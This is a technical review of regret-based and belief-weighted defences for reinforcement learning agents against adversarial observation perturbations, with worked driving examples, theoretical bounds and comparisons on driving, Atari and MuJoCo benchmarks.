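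The last term is the discounted CCER of the rest of the run, averaged over the states that would come next if the observation were true.

The word "contradictory" refers to the possibility that the best action for the observed state is wrong for the true state. CCER counts the worst nearby reward at every step, whether or not anyone is attacking, because its formula doesn't include an adversary $\mu$.

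CCER is therefore the total cost of an ordinary Markov decision process with step regret as the cost and the original transitions, so it has optimal substructure. To see this, we can fix the action at step $t$ and compare continuing with $\pi^{\perp}$, a policy that has the lowest possible CCER from every observation at step $t+1$, to continuing with any other policy.

1. The step regret at $t$ depends only on $z_t$ and the action taken there, so it is the same for both.
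2. The probabilities of the next observation also depend only on $z_t$ and that action, so they are the same for both.
3. From each possible next observation, $\pi^{\perp}$ has a CCER no higher than the other policy's. Averaging with the same probabilities preserves this order, and so does multiplying by $\gamma$.
4. Adding the same step regret to both sides leaves $\pi^{\perp}$ with a total no higher than the other policy's.

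For exact regret, the argument fails at step 2. The nominal value continues from the states that follow the observed state, while the attacked value continues from those that follow the true state. These two sets of next states have different distributions, so the rest of the regret is not an average of later regrets.

At the junction, CCER is 0 for driving normally and 1 for dawdling, the same ranking as on the fast road. The rankings match only because the calculation leaves out the closed road, which the agent never takes when it reads the sign correctly. The total therefore excludes the 10 points that the agent can lose by following the false sign.

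### When the car stops

Suppose a car faces the same reading and the same three choices at every step.

| Action | Reward as observed | Lowest nearby reward | Step regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 | −4 | 5 |
| Ease off | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, repeating an action forever multiplies each number by 100. Keeping speed has a value of 100 and a CCER of 500, easing off has a value of 80 and a CCER of 20, and stopping has 0 for both. An agent that minimises CCER alone stops the car, even though easing off earns more than stopping in every nearby state.

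Belaire and colleagues' utility function, value minus the caution weight $\beta$ times CCER, can avoid such results. Per step, keeping speed scores $1 - 5\beta$, easing off scores $0.8 - 0.2\beta$, and stopping scores 0. Keeping speed is best when $\beta$ is below 1/24 (about 0.04), easing off is best between 1/24 and 4, and above 4 the car stops again. The discount factor does not affect these thresholds because it scales value and CCER equally.

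An agent that could choose any action would therefore drive sensibly over a wide range of caution weights. But RAD-DRN, the algorithm for which Belaire and colleagues propose this utility, is restricted in which actions it can choose.

### RAD-DRN

RAD stands for "regret-based adversarial defense" and DRN for "deep regret network". RAD-DRN adapts DQN by accumulating regret instead of reward and choosing the action with the lowest estimate instead of the highest. Its network learns

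$$\delta(z,a) = c(z,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a'} \delta(z',a')\Big].$$

Training takes place entirely in an undisturbed environment. At each step, the agent usually takes the action with the lowest estimated $\delta$ and occasionally a random one. It computes the step regret, stores the transition in memory, and samples a small batch of past transitions. For each transition in the batch, the training target is the step regret plus $\gamma$ times the lowest $\delta$ at the next observation. Each update reduces the squared error between the network's estimates and these targets. As in DQN, a second copy of the network supplies the targets and receives the latest weights only at intervals, which keeps the targets steady.

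The resulting policy minimises CCER but may be too cautious, so Belaire and colleagues also train an ordinary DQN to maximise value. They then train a third policy on the utility function for 500 episodes, again without attacks. At each observation, this policy can choose only between the action the DQN would take and the one the regret network would take.

In the driving example, those two actions are keeping speed and stopping. The car keeps speed when $\beta$ is below 0.2 and stops when $\beta$ is above 0.2, but it can never choose to ease off. Belaire and colleagues introduced the restriction to exclude actions that are suboptimal by both measures. But a good compromise is often slightly suboptimal by both measures, so the restriction excludes it too.

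The threshold of 0.2 falls within the range that designers use. *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024), later retitled *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, sets its robustness weight to 0.2 and describes this as the value used in earlier work, including the regret paper. The switch may work better on a road where conditions vary, because the car can keep its speed wherever a misreading would do little harm. Where a misreading could do a lot of harm, the car still has to choose between full speed and the most cautious action.

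### Ten neighbours per step

A neighbourhood contains too many states to check them all, so Belaire and colleagues sample 10 states within a radius of 3/255 and take the lowest reward among them. They tried samples of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and found 10 sufficient without a noticeable loss of speed. Changing the radius to 2/255 or 5/255 made little difference to final performance.

The lowest of ten samples can be much higher than the true minimum. Suppose keeping speed earns −4 in 5% of the neighbourhood and 1 everywhere else. Ten random samples miss the dangerous 5% about 60% of the time, which gives a step regret of 0. Over many visits, the network learns the average, which is about 2 instead of the true value of 5. With 2 samples the average would be about 0.5, and with 20 it would be about 3.2.

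Sampling therefore gives less weight to rare dangers than the formula does. This may make the agent less overcautious, but a low estimated CCER does not guarantee robustness, whereas the convex relaxation in CARRL gives a guaranteed lower bound on value. The training radius is also small compared with some of the test attacks. The MAD attack on MuJoCo uses a radius of 0.15, nearly 13 times as large, so any protection against it must come from behaviour that generalises beyond the states compared in training.

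### RAD-PPO

RAD-DRN needs a separate estimate for each action, which is impractical when the actions are continuous forces. RAD-PPO instead adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, Belaire and colleagues derive the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\, \delta^{\pi_\theta}_{\text{CCER}}(z_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\delta^{\pi_\theta}_{\text{CCER}}(z,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid z)\big].$$

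This is the standard policy gradient with regret in place of return. The derivation starts from the CCER of an observation, written as an average over actions. The product rule then gives one term for the change in the action probabilities and another for the change in later CCER. Expanding the second term in the same way at each later observation leaves only terms of the first kind, because the step regrets and the transitions do not depend on $\theta$.

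PPO normally uses an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average at that observation. RAD-PPO flips the sign, since low regret is good:

$$A^{\text{CCER}}(z,a) = -\big[\delta^{\pi_\theta}_{\text{CCER}}(z,a) - \delta^{\pi_\theta}_{\text{CCER}}(z)\big].$$

If the car in the example starts by choosing each of its three actions a third of the time, the average step regret is about 1.73, and the advantages are −3.27 for keeping speed, 1.53 for easing off and 1.73 for stopping. At first, training mainly discourages keeping speed and favours the other two actions almost equally. Once the car no longer keeps speed and chooses equally between the other two, the advantages are −0.1 for easing off and 0.1 for stopping. The car therefore still learns to stop, but training takes longer.

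These formulas contain no value term, but the trained robots still learn to run, so the implementation probably keeps ordinary reward in the objective. For MuJoCo, Belaire and colleagues built their method into the code for WocaR, whose loss includes ordinary reward. Their successor paper attributes a robustness weight to the earlier work, and its own update explicitly subtracts a weighted error term from the ordinary advantage.

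RAD-PPO trains without attacks, so it has no adversary to fit. Belaire and colleagues report that RAD-PPO needs less than 40% of the 2 million frames of experience that PA-ATLA required on HalfCheetah. However, in their appendix they describe 200,000 frames as sufficient for MuJoCo but give about 2 million for the models they released, so the saving may not apply to those models.

### RAD-CHT

RAD-CHT does train against adversaries. It uses cognitive hierarchy theory, a model from behavioural economics in which each player assumes that the others reason less deeply. At level 0, both the agent and the adversary act at random. The level-1 agent learns to minimise regret against the random adversary, while the level-1 adversary learns the perturbations that most reduce the random agent's return. At level $k$, each side prepares for opponents from all the lower levels.

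The agent's step regret at level $k$ is

$$R(z_t, \pi(z_t)) - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} P^{(k)}(i)\, R\big(s_t^{(i)}, \pi(z_t)\big),$$

where $s_t^{(i)}$ is the state that the level-$i$ adversary would have disguised as $z_t$. The weights follow a Poisson distribution with mean $k-1$, cut off above level $k-1$ and rescaled to add up to 1. For $k = 3$, this gives weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to levels 0, 1 and 2.

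Suppose keeping speed earns 1 in the observed state, and 1, −1 and −4 in the states that those three adversaries would disguise. Its average reward over the disguised states is then −1.8, so its step regret is 2.8. The step regret would be 5 if only the worst state counted. It can also be negative, if the disguised states are better than the observed one. RAD-CHT thus replaces the minimum in CCER with an average over plausible attackers, which brings it closer to the belief weighting in the successor paper.

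The adversary trains by a standard policy gradient, which makes a perturbation more likely when the run that followed it had a low return for the lower-level agents. Its objective covers the whole run, so it can learn to lead an agent into a bad state several steps later, whereas the agent's step regret compares only immediate rewards.

RAD-CHT is less prone to overfitting than training against one attacker, but it still depends on how well a few learned adversaries represent the attacks it will face. It also needs a lot of memory. Belaire and colleagues left it out of the Atari tests because their hardware could not hold the models for every level in memory at once.

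### What the approximation leaves out

The CCER formula compares immediate rewards. Belaire and colleagues say that minimising CCER roughly amounts to avoiding states where a false observation has a very different Q-value from the true state, but Q-values also include later rewards. The CARRL variant that penalises the gap between an action's highest and lowest Q-values is closer to their description.

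The omission matters most when the effects of a small misreading grow. Suppose the car observes 30 metres of space when there are really 25. If the error stays the same size, the true state remains in the neighbourhood of the expected state, and the next step regret can still account for it. If the error grows, perhaps because another driver brakes hard in response, the true state soon lies outside every neighbourhood that CCER checks. The false sign at the junction is an extreme case, since one misreading puts the car on a different road.

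CCER can also be too high, because it takes the worst case at each step separately, although the true states in a single run must follow from one another. The sum may therefore include two losses that cannot both occur, as in the roadworks example. So CCER alone does not prove that a policy is vulnerable or that it is safe.

Treating the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process has another drawback. Such a process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so minimising CCER never requires randomness, but randomness can help under observation attacks. In an example with three states and two actions, Zhang and colleagues showed that none of the eight deterministic policies did better against the worst attack than choosing between the two actions with equal probability.

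The step regret also requires rewards for states that the agent has not visited. In a driving simulator, a designer can calculate these from the vehicles' positions and speeds. This is harder in Atari games, because a screen with a few altered pixels usually does not match any state of the game and so has no reward. RAD-PPO uses an attached DQN to estimate the minimum reward. This estimate may vary across a neighbourhood because the rewards differ or because the network misjudges altered images, so a low CCER could merely mean that the network's estimates are stable.

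Even accurate rewards provide little signal when they are sparse. In Pong, the agent receives a reward only when someone scores a point. On nearly every other step, all actions earn zero in every nearby state, so the step regret is also zero. Belaire and colleagues report that this limits RAD-DRN in Pong but not RAD-PPO, and they attribute the difference to PPO's superiority over value-based learning. That explanation seems incomplete, because if all the step regrets are zero, the CCER advantage is zero too. An ordinary reward term in RAD-PPO's objective would better explain how it learned the game.

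### Bounds on the difference

The 2024 regret paper proves three propositions, which establish CCER's optimal substructure, the gradient for RAD-PPO and the gradient for the adversary in RAD-CHT. None of them bounds the gap between CCER and exact regret. Other work does bound exact regret, such as the result behind the SA-MDP regularisers and a version of it with KL divergence in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023). These bounds depend on how far an attack can shift the action probabilities and don't involve CCER.

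The closest result is in the successor paper, where Belaire and colleagues prove a bound for C-ACoE. C-ACoE differs from CCER in averaging the reward over a belief about the true state and in drawing the next observation from a run under attack. With rewards between 0 and 1, the exact loss of value differs from C-ACoE by at most

$$\frac{\gamma K \Xi}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $K$ is the highest nominal value of any state, and $\Xi$ is the largest total variation distance between the next observations the agent would expect without an attack and those it receives under one.

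Their argument carries over to CCER in one direction. The actual difference in reward at each step is never more than the step regret, so for any allowed adversary,

$$V^{\pi}(z) - V^{\pi,\mu}(z) \;\le\; \delta^{\pi}_{\text{CCER}}(z) + \frac{\gamma\,\Xi\,(K + C)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $C$ is the policy's highest CCER from any observation. The extra $C$ allows for the fact that CCER takes its next observation from an undisturbed run. There is no matching lower bound of this kind, because the worst nearby states may never occur together.

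The allowance is usually too large to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it exceeds $K$ once $\Xi$ is just over 0.01, and regret cannot exceed $K$ anyway when rewards are never negative. If the dynamics are deterministic, as in most simulated physics, $\Xi$ is 1 whenever an attack changes the next observation, however small the change, because total variation distance measures only how much two distributions overlap.

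Belaire and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and prove a second bound for C-ACoE using Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose the nominal value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, and the next-state distributions of two neighbouring states are never more than $\xi$ apart. The difference is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma L(\xi + \epsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

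This allowance shrinks as the perturbations get smaller, as long as the dynamics do not amplify them. But if $\xi$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the allowance is still about $20L$. $L$ is large wherever a small change in position can turn a safe pass into a crash.

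## Weighing possible true states by belief

CCER penalizes an action based on the worst state that a false observation could hide, however unlikely that state is. In their follow-up paper, Belaire and colleagues replace this worst case with an average over the possible true states, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. They argue that an observation attack hides part of the true state, and that earlier defences are too weak or too cautious because they do not account for this.

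### A partly hidden state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent's observations depend on the true state but may not reveal it. The agent keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each possible true state. When it takes action $a$ and then observes $z'$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(z' \mid s')\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(z' \mid b,a)}.$$

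The sum gives the probability of the next state $s'$ before the agent observes $z'$, and $P(z' \mid s')$ is the probability of observing $z'$ when the true state is $s'$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent can use the current belief in place of the whole history when choosing actions.

Suppose the car assigns an 80% probability to a gap of 30 metres and 20% to a gap of 25 metres. An adversary reports a 25-metre gap as 30 metres half the time and otherwise leaves the reading alone. If the car reads 30 metres, the probability that the gap is really 25 metres is 0.1/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 11%. It would be 20% if the adversary altered every 25-metre reading, and zero if it altered none.

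When the adversary follows a fixed rule, the agent's problem is exactly a POMDP, and the rule determines $P(z' \mid s')$. The rule may give several states the same observation, a case that the earlier definition of same-policy regret had to exclude.

The agent does not know the adversary's rule, however. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) instead tracks which states are possible, without assigning probabilities to them. Suppose the radius is 5 metres, and the gap can shrink by up to 2 metres between readings but cannot grow. A reading of 30 means the gap is between 25 and 35 metres, so the next gap must be between 23 and 35. If the next reading is 38, the gap must also be at least 33, which leaves only 33 to 35. The agent takes the action with the highest worst-case value over this smaller set. This is still a maximin rule,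 but the agent has used past readings to rule out many of the bad cases. Sun and Zheng leave open whether an attacker could learn to manipulate the set.

### Adversarial counterfactual error

Belaire and colleagues do use probabilities. They write $V(z)$ for the policy's nominal value if the observation is true, and $U(b)$ for the value of the same policy under attack when the belief is $b$. The adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE) is

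$$V(z) - U(b).$$

This is same-policy regret restated for beliefs. It is defined for one given adversary, not as a maximum over adversaries. Both values must use the same policy, so the definition lets the policy depend on past observations and actions, which an agent under attack may need and an undisturbed agent can ignore. A car that always brakes has little or no error, so Belaire and colleagues maximise nominal value while minimising the error.

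Computing the exact error runs into the same difficulties as exact regret, so they minimise a sum of one-step differences, the cumulative adversarial counterfactual error (C-ACoE):

$$\delta(z,b) = R(z,a) - R(b,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(z',b')\big], \qquad R(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

Here $a$ is the policy's action, and the next observation and belief come from a run under attack. In the earlier example, keeping speed earned 1 in the observed state and −4 in the worst nearby state, so CCER adds 5. If the belief assigns a probability of 20% to the worst state and 80% to the observed state, C-ACoE adds 1.

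The one-step difference can also be negative. In an earlier example, an action earned 1 in the observed state, 0.9 in the worst possible state and 5 in the best. If all three states are equally likely, the average reward is 2.3 and the error is −1.3. C-ACoE therefore lets a possible gain in one state offset a possible loss in another, whereas CCER counts only the loss.

### What the bound leaves out

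The total variation bound given earlier is Theorem 3.2 of the paper:

$$\big|V(z) - U(b) - \delta(z,b)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma K \Xi}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ is the highest nominal value and $\Xi$ limits the transition mismatch between runs with and without an attack. The proof has four steps.

1. Subtract the recursive equation for $U$ from the one for $V$. This gives the one-step reward difference plus a difference between two expected future values, which are averages over different distributions.
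2. Add and subtract the expected nominal value of the next observation under attack. The future part then splits into $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(z') - U(b')]$, which is next step's error, and a leftover that compares the same function $V$ under the two distributions.
3. The leftover is at most $\gamma K \Xi$, because $V$ lies between 0 and $K$.
4. Apply the same argument to next step's error, and so on. The reward differences add up to $\delta(z,b)$, and the leftovers add up to at most $\gamma K \Xi\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$.

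With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, $K = 100$ and a mismatch of 0.1, the bound is 990, although the exact error cannot exceed 100. Even with $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is informative only when the mismatch is below about 0.11.

The leftover can also contain the whole loss. At the junction in the earlier example, a correct sign leads the car to a fast road worth 10, and an altered one leads it to a closed road worth nothing. If the car assigns probability 0.3 to the sign being false, then $V$ is 10 and $U$ is 7, ignoring discounting. C-ACoE is still zero, because the turn earns nothing either way and the car reads its surroundings correctly afterwards. The 3-point gap between $V$ and $U$ equals $K$ times the mismatch, the maximum under step 3. C-ACoE therefore fails to measure the harm from the false sign, as CCER does, even though it includes the steps the car takes on the closed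 road.

Belaire and colleagues leave the transition mismatch out of training because, they say, the defender cannot control it. The defender cannot control $\Xi$, which is a maximum over all actions, but the mismatch varies from action to action. A car can avoid it altogether by taking a route with no critical sign, but the method does not train the car to prefer such a route.

The Wasserstein version of the bound replaces $K\Xi$ with $L(\xi+\epsilon)$. Here $L$ limits how fast $V$ changes between states, and $\xi$ limits how far apart the next-state distributions of two neighbouring states can be. Every state in the belief is within $\epsilon$ of the observation, so the true next state is on average within $\xi$ of what the agent expects. The adversary can move the next observation by another $\epsilon$, which gives $\xi+\epsilon$. But if a state with value 100 lies 0.05 from a crash with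 value 0, $L$ is at least 2,000, so neither bound guarantees much in the situations where protection matters most.

### Two ways to form a belief

The agent needs a belief about the true state but does not know the adversary's rule, so Belaire and colleagues guess what a sensible attacker would do. An attack is effective if it changes the agent's action, so they reason that a nearby state is more likely to be the true one if the policy would act differently there.

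Their first construction, A2B, measures this with KL divergence:

$$b(s) = \frac{e^{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(z))}}{\sum_{s' \in N(z)} e^{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(s')\,\|\,\pi(z))}}.$$

The exponent is the same quantity that the MAD attack maximises. A2B does not account for whether the attacker had a better option than showing $z$. From some states, an attacker could have caused a much larger change by showing something else, so it probably would have done so.

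The second construction, A3B (adversary-attack-aware belief estimation), corrects for this by comparing $z$ with $\mu(s)$, the observation that an assumed attack would show in state $s$:

$$b(s) = \frac{e^{h(s)}}{\sum_{s' \in N(z)} e^{h(s')}}, \qquad h(s) = \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(z)\,\|\,\pi(s))}{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\mu(s))\,\|\,\pi(s))}.$$

If $\mu$ is the attack that maximises this divergence, the score $h$ lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when showing $z$ is the attacker's best option.

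Suppose the car reads a gap of 30 metres, the radius is 5 metres, and the true gap could be 30, 28 or 25 metres. The car usually overtakes when it reads 28 metres or more and usually stays behind when it reads 25 metres or less.

| True gap | Chance of overtaking | A2B exponent | A2B belief | A3B score | A3B belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m, as observed | 90% | 0 | 13% | 0 | 21% |
| 28 m | 80% | 0.04 | 13% | 0.03 | 22% |
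| 25 m | 10% | 1.76 | 74% | 1 | 57% |

If the true distance is 25 metres, the attacker has no better option than to show 30, which makes the car pull out. If the true distance is 28 metres, the attacker would do better to show 25, which makes the car hang back. A reading of 30 is therefore weak evidence that the true distance is 28.

Suppose overtaking earns 1 when the gap is 30 or 28 metres and −4 when it is 25 metres. The one-step error is then 3.7 with A2B and 2.9 with A3B. If all three gaps were equally likely, the error would be 1.7. CCER would give 5.

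A3B also limits how suspicious the agent can become. When scores lie between 0 and 1, no state can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as another. With ten candidate states, none can have a probability above 23%. A2B has no such limit because KL divergence is unbounded, so one state can have a probability close to 1.

### When nobody is attacking

Neither formula includes the transition function, the previous belief or any estimate of how often attacks happen. Belaire and colleagues say they base their balance of risk and reward on an "empirical belief about the adversary obtained from observations", but the observation only determines which neighbourhood the agent considers, and the probabilities come from the policy's own behaviour there.

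Under A2B, no candidate is less probable than the observed state, because the observed state's KL divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value. With ten candidates, the agent therefore gives the observed state a probability of at most 10%, even if every observation so far has been correct. When states are continuous, the methods draw candidates at random from the neighbourhood, so the observed state is almost never among them.

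In the first example, where the gap was 30 or 25 metres, Bayes' rule gave a 25-metre gap a probability ranging from zero with no attacker to 20% with one who altered every 25-metre reading. With the policy in the table, A2B would give it 85% in all of these cases.

These are beliefs about the true state on the assumption that someone is attacking. The robustness weight $\lambda$, which plays the part of the caution weight, reduces their effect. The one-step score of an action is

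$$R(z,a) - \lambda\big(R(z,a) - R(b,a)\big) = (1-\lambda)\,R(z,a) + \lambda\,R(b,a),$$

so the agent behaves as if the observation were true with probability $1-\lambda$ and the belief applied otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value Belaire and colleagues use, the 25-metre gap in the table gets a total weight of about 15% under A2B. The implied rate of attack is the designer's choice, and the agent does not revise it after a thousand clean trips or a thousand attacked ones.

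When no attacker is present, the 15% lowers reward without any benefit. Overtaking scores 0.26 in the example, so if hanging back always earns 0.5, the car hangs back and gives up half a point each time. A designer may accept this loss as protection, because an attacker could appear without warning, but its size depends on how the policy happens to behave in nearby states.

That dependence also makes the objective shift during training. Once the car has learned to hang back at all three distances, its policy is the same at each, so A2B gives each a probability of one third. Overtaking at 30 metres then scores 0.67 and is preferable again. Training might settle on a mixture of the two actions or alternate between them.

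### Delta-PPO and delta-DQN

In Proposition 4.1, Belaire and colleagues treat C-ACoE as the total cost of an ordinary Markov decision process in which the states are the observations, the cost is the one-step error, and the transitions include the attack. Standard algorithms can therefore learn C-ACoE, as they can CCER. The equivalence requires the cost of an action to stay fixed. When the belief is computed from the changing policy, that cost is only approximately fixed.

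Delta-PPO ($\delta$-PPO) trains a second network to estimate C-ACoE and subtracts the estimate from the ordinary advantage:

$$A(z,a) - \lambda\,\delta(z,a).$$

The rest of PPO stays the same. In the earlier three-action example, suppose the neighbourhood contains only the observed state and the worst one, and an untrained car picks each action a third of the time in both. The two states then look equally suspicious under A2B, so the belief is 50% for each. (A3B's score is 0/0 for such a policy, so an implementation needs a rule for that case.)

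| Action | Ordinary advantage | One-step error | Combined, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.4 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| Ease off | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Stop | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The car learns to ease off, but it would learn to stop under the regret formulas for RAD-PPO, which contain no value term. Easing off is better than keeping speed when $\lambda$ times the probability of the bad state exceeds 1/24, which for $\lambda = 0.2$ means a probability above about 21%.

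Delta-DQN ($\delta$-DQN) keeps one network for $Q$ and another for C-ACoE, and usually takes the action

$$\arg\max_a \big[Q(z,a) - \lambda\,\delta(z,a)\big].$$

At each training step, it samples nearby states, computes their beliefs and stores the one-step error with the transition. The error network then learns as RAD-DRN's regret network does, with this error in place of the step regret. The $Q$ network learns from rewards in the usual way. (The published pseudocode has a minimum over next actions in the $Q$ target as well, presumably a misprint for the maximum.)

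Unlike RAD-DRN, which could choose only between the highest-value action and the lowest-regret one, $\delta$-DQN considers every action, so it can find a compromise such as easing off. But $Q$ is estimated as if the car will maximise reward from then on, and $\delta$ as if it will minimise error. The car will do neither, so the score that combines them is too favourable to actions that lead to places where the two aims conflict, such as heavy traffic.

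Belaire and colleagues report that small changes to $\lambda$ make little difference. On HalfCheetah, however, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced both the nominal return and the return under the MAD attack, so extra caution eventually stopped improving protection.

They also found that using 2, 10 or 20 neighbouring states made no significant difference, which they attribute to the exponential in the belief formulas giving more weight to extreme values. That explanation is doubtful because the formulas can only weight states that have been sampled, and two random states will usually not include a rare extreme one. The result may instead mean that performance on this task depends little on the details of the belief.

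### Defences that assume an adversary

Another way to choose the belief is to use game theory to work out what the best possible attacker would do. Belaire and colleagues object that such methods take a lot of computation and can make the agent too cautious, because they assume an adversary is always present.

The most direct example is a later paper, *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026). It treats the observation attack as a game in which the adversary sees everything, the agent sees only what the adversary shows it, and both may remember the past. It splits each time step in two, so that the adversary first picks an observation and the agent then acts. An existing solver for games with one uninformed player narrows upper and lower bounds on the game's value until they nearly meet. The resulting strategies form an approximate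 Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

The equilibrium depends on the game's starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that in some problems no policy is the most robust from every starting state, even if the agent can use its whole history. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues had shown this only for policies without memory.

Memory can help either side. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues solved by hand, the agent's value was 0.25 when neither player could use history and 0 when both could, because the adversary could tailor its false reports to the agent's first move. On the Atari game Freeway, planned 12 steps ahead from two starting screens that an adversary could pass off as each other, memory helped the agent:

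| Freeway setting | Agent's value |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.857 |
| Adversary, both players use history | 0.817 |
| Adversary, neither player uses history | 0.759 |

These figures also help test the objection that assuming an ever-present adversary makes a policy too cautious. An equilibrium policy achieves at least about 0.817 against every allowed adversary, including one that leaves all observations unchanged, so its value without an attack must lie between 0.817 and 0.857. The assumption therefore lowers that value by at most about 5% in this test, although the loss could be larger in tasks where the adversary has more power.

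The objection about computation is stronger. On randomly generated games, every two extra planning steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30. A ten-step game with four actions took 2,200 seconds to solve, but a MuJoCo run can last 1,000 steps. Approximate methods can handle longer tasks. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) computed approximate equilibria for continuous control tasks in which successive perturbations depend on one another. Its method, GRAD, was more robust than earlier defences to both these attacks and ordinary ones.

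A2B and A3B also assume an attacker whenever they form a belief, and $\lambda$ then reduces that belief's influence. They differ from the game-theoretic methods in that the designer can adjust this reduction, and a formula replaces the search for the attacker's best strategy.

An agent could instead learn from experience whether it is under attack. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) train a set of policies in advance, none of which is dominated by another. After deployment, they shift weight among the policies according to the rewards each earns. Their method, called Protected, can therefore become less cautious when attacks are weak or absent. Belaire and colleagues point out that it adapts only between complete runs and uses 800 of them, which is too late to help a car that crashes on the first run. Their own agents need no trial period, but they never learn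 when there is no attack.

### Using earlier observations

Belaire and colleagues acknowledge two main limits of their method. Its beliefs use only the current observation, although combining several observations might help against attackers who plan many steps ahead. The beliefs also depend on how well KL divergence measures an attack's strength. They found that it worked better than distance between states or lowest reward, but a large change in action probabilities need not cause a large loss, which is also the weakness of the MAD attack.

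To test the first limit, they gave A3B a network with memory and extended the belief to pairs of states, one each for the current and previous observations. The scores compare the policy's actions on the pair $(s_1, s_0)$ with its actions on the two observations, and summing over $s_0$ gives the belief in $s_1$. With ten candidates for each observation, there are 100 pairs to score.

The gains were small on most tasks. On HalfCheetah, return under the MAD attack rose from 4,986 to 5,002, and on Hopper from 3,370 to 3,411. The largest improvement was on highway-fast-v0 without an attack, from 25.8 to 28.8, but the paper's main results list 23.8 for the same memoryless agent, so a difference of this size may not be meaningful. Belaire and colleagues conclude that history is not necessary and that its small benefit does not justify the extra computation.

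That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The belief over pairs still contains no transition function, so it does not account for whether $s_1$ could have followed $s_0$. In the earlier example, successive readings of 30 and 38 metres meant that the second gap had to be between 33 and 35 metres. The pair formula would still give weight to a gap of 43 metres, which the car could not have reached. Sun and Zheng use history mainly to rule out impossible sequences, and this experiment did not try that.

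Belaire and colleagues, however, take another of their experiments as evidence that partial observability is the central difficulty. When they limited Protected to a history of one state, its HalfCheetah return under the MAD attack was 2,241, compared with 4,792 for the full method. But its return without an attack was also less than half that of the full method, so much of the drop may have nothing to do with detecting attacks.

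## How the regret methods score against standard defences

Nearly all the published scores for regret-trained agents come from two sets of experiments by the group that devised the methods. The group's 2024 paper covers RAD-DRN, RAD-PPO and RAD-CHT, and its follow-up, a 2025 conference paper, covers A2B and A3B. In both, the regret agents usually scored higher under attack than agents with standard defences such as RADIAL, WocaR and CARRL. The lead is large on one driving task and smaller on most simulated robots, but it is less certain because the attackers were fairly weak and some of the figures conflict.

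### The 2024 experiments

Belaire and colleagues ran their tests on four driving tasks, four Atari games and three MuJoCo tasks. In driving and Atari, the main attacker was a "worst-case policy", a separate Q-learning agent that learned which false observations would lower the victim's return most. In driving, it made a nearby vehicle appear slightly out of position, and in Atari it shifted the picture up or down by several pixels. On MuJoCo, they used the MAD attack with a radius of 0.15. They also ran PGD attacks on every task, with a radius of 3/255 for driving and 5/255 elsewhere. Each score is the average of 500 runs, ten for each of 50 random seeds.

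The table gives the scores on highway-fast-v0, with the share of nominal return that each attack removed.

| Method | Nominal | Worst-case policy | Lost | PGD | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 24.91 | 3.68 | 85% | 15.71 | 37% |
| PPO, no defence | 22.80 | 13.63 | 40% | 15.21 | 33% |
| CARRL | 24.40 | 4.86 | 80% | 12.43 | 49% |
| RADIAL | 28.55 | 2.42 | 92% | 14.97 | 48% |
| WocaR | 21.49 | 6.15 | 71% | 6.19 | 71% |
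| RAD-DRN | 24.85 | 22.65 | 9% | 18.80 | 24% |
| RAD-PPO | 21.01 | 20.59 | 2% | 20.02 | 5% |
| RAD-CHT | 21.83 | 21.10 | 3% | 21.48 | 2% |

The regret agents did far better than the rest, but the standard defences did suspiciously badly. Under both attacks, all three scored below undefended PPO. The RADIAL and WocaR agents were built on DQN, so undefended DQN is a fairer comparison for them, but RADIAL scored below that too. If a defence makes an agent no safer, its settings probably did not suit the task. Part of RAD-PPO's lead may also come from PPO itself, which resisted the worst-case policy much better than DQN did. PPO cannot explain the whole lead, because RAD-DRN builds on DQN and still scored 22.65.

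Belaire and colleagues' scores include exceptions to their conclusion that their methods beat every other robust approach in all the driving environments. On the roundabout task, CARRL scored 9.75 both without an attack and under the worst-case policy, where the best regret agent, RAD-DRN, scored 9.33. Undefended PPO fell only from 10.33 to 9.23 there, so the attack was too mild to distinguish the methods. On the merging task under PGD, CARRL scored 12.02, higher than RAD-DRN and RAD-PPO but lower than RAD-CHT, which scored 13.01.

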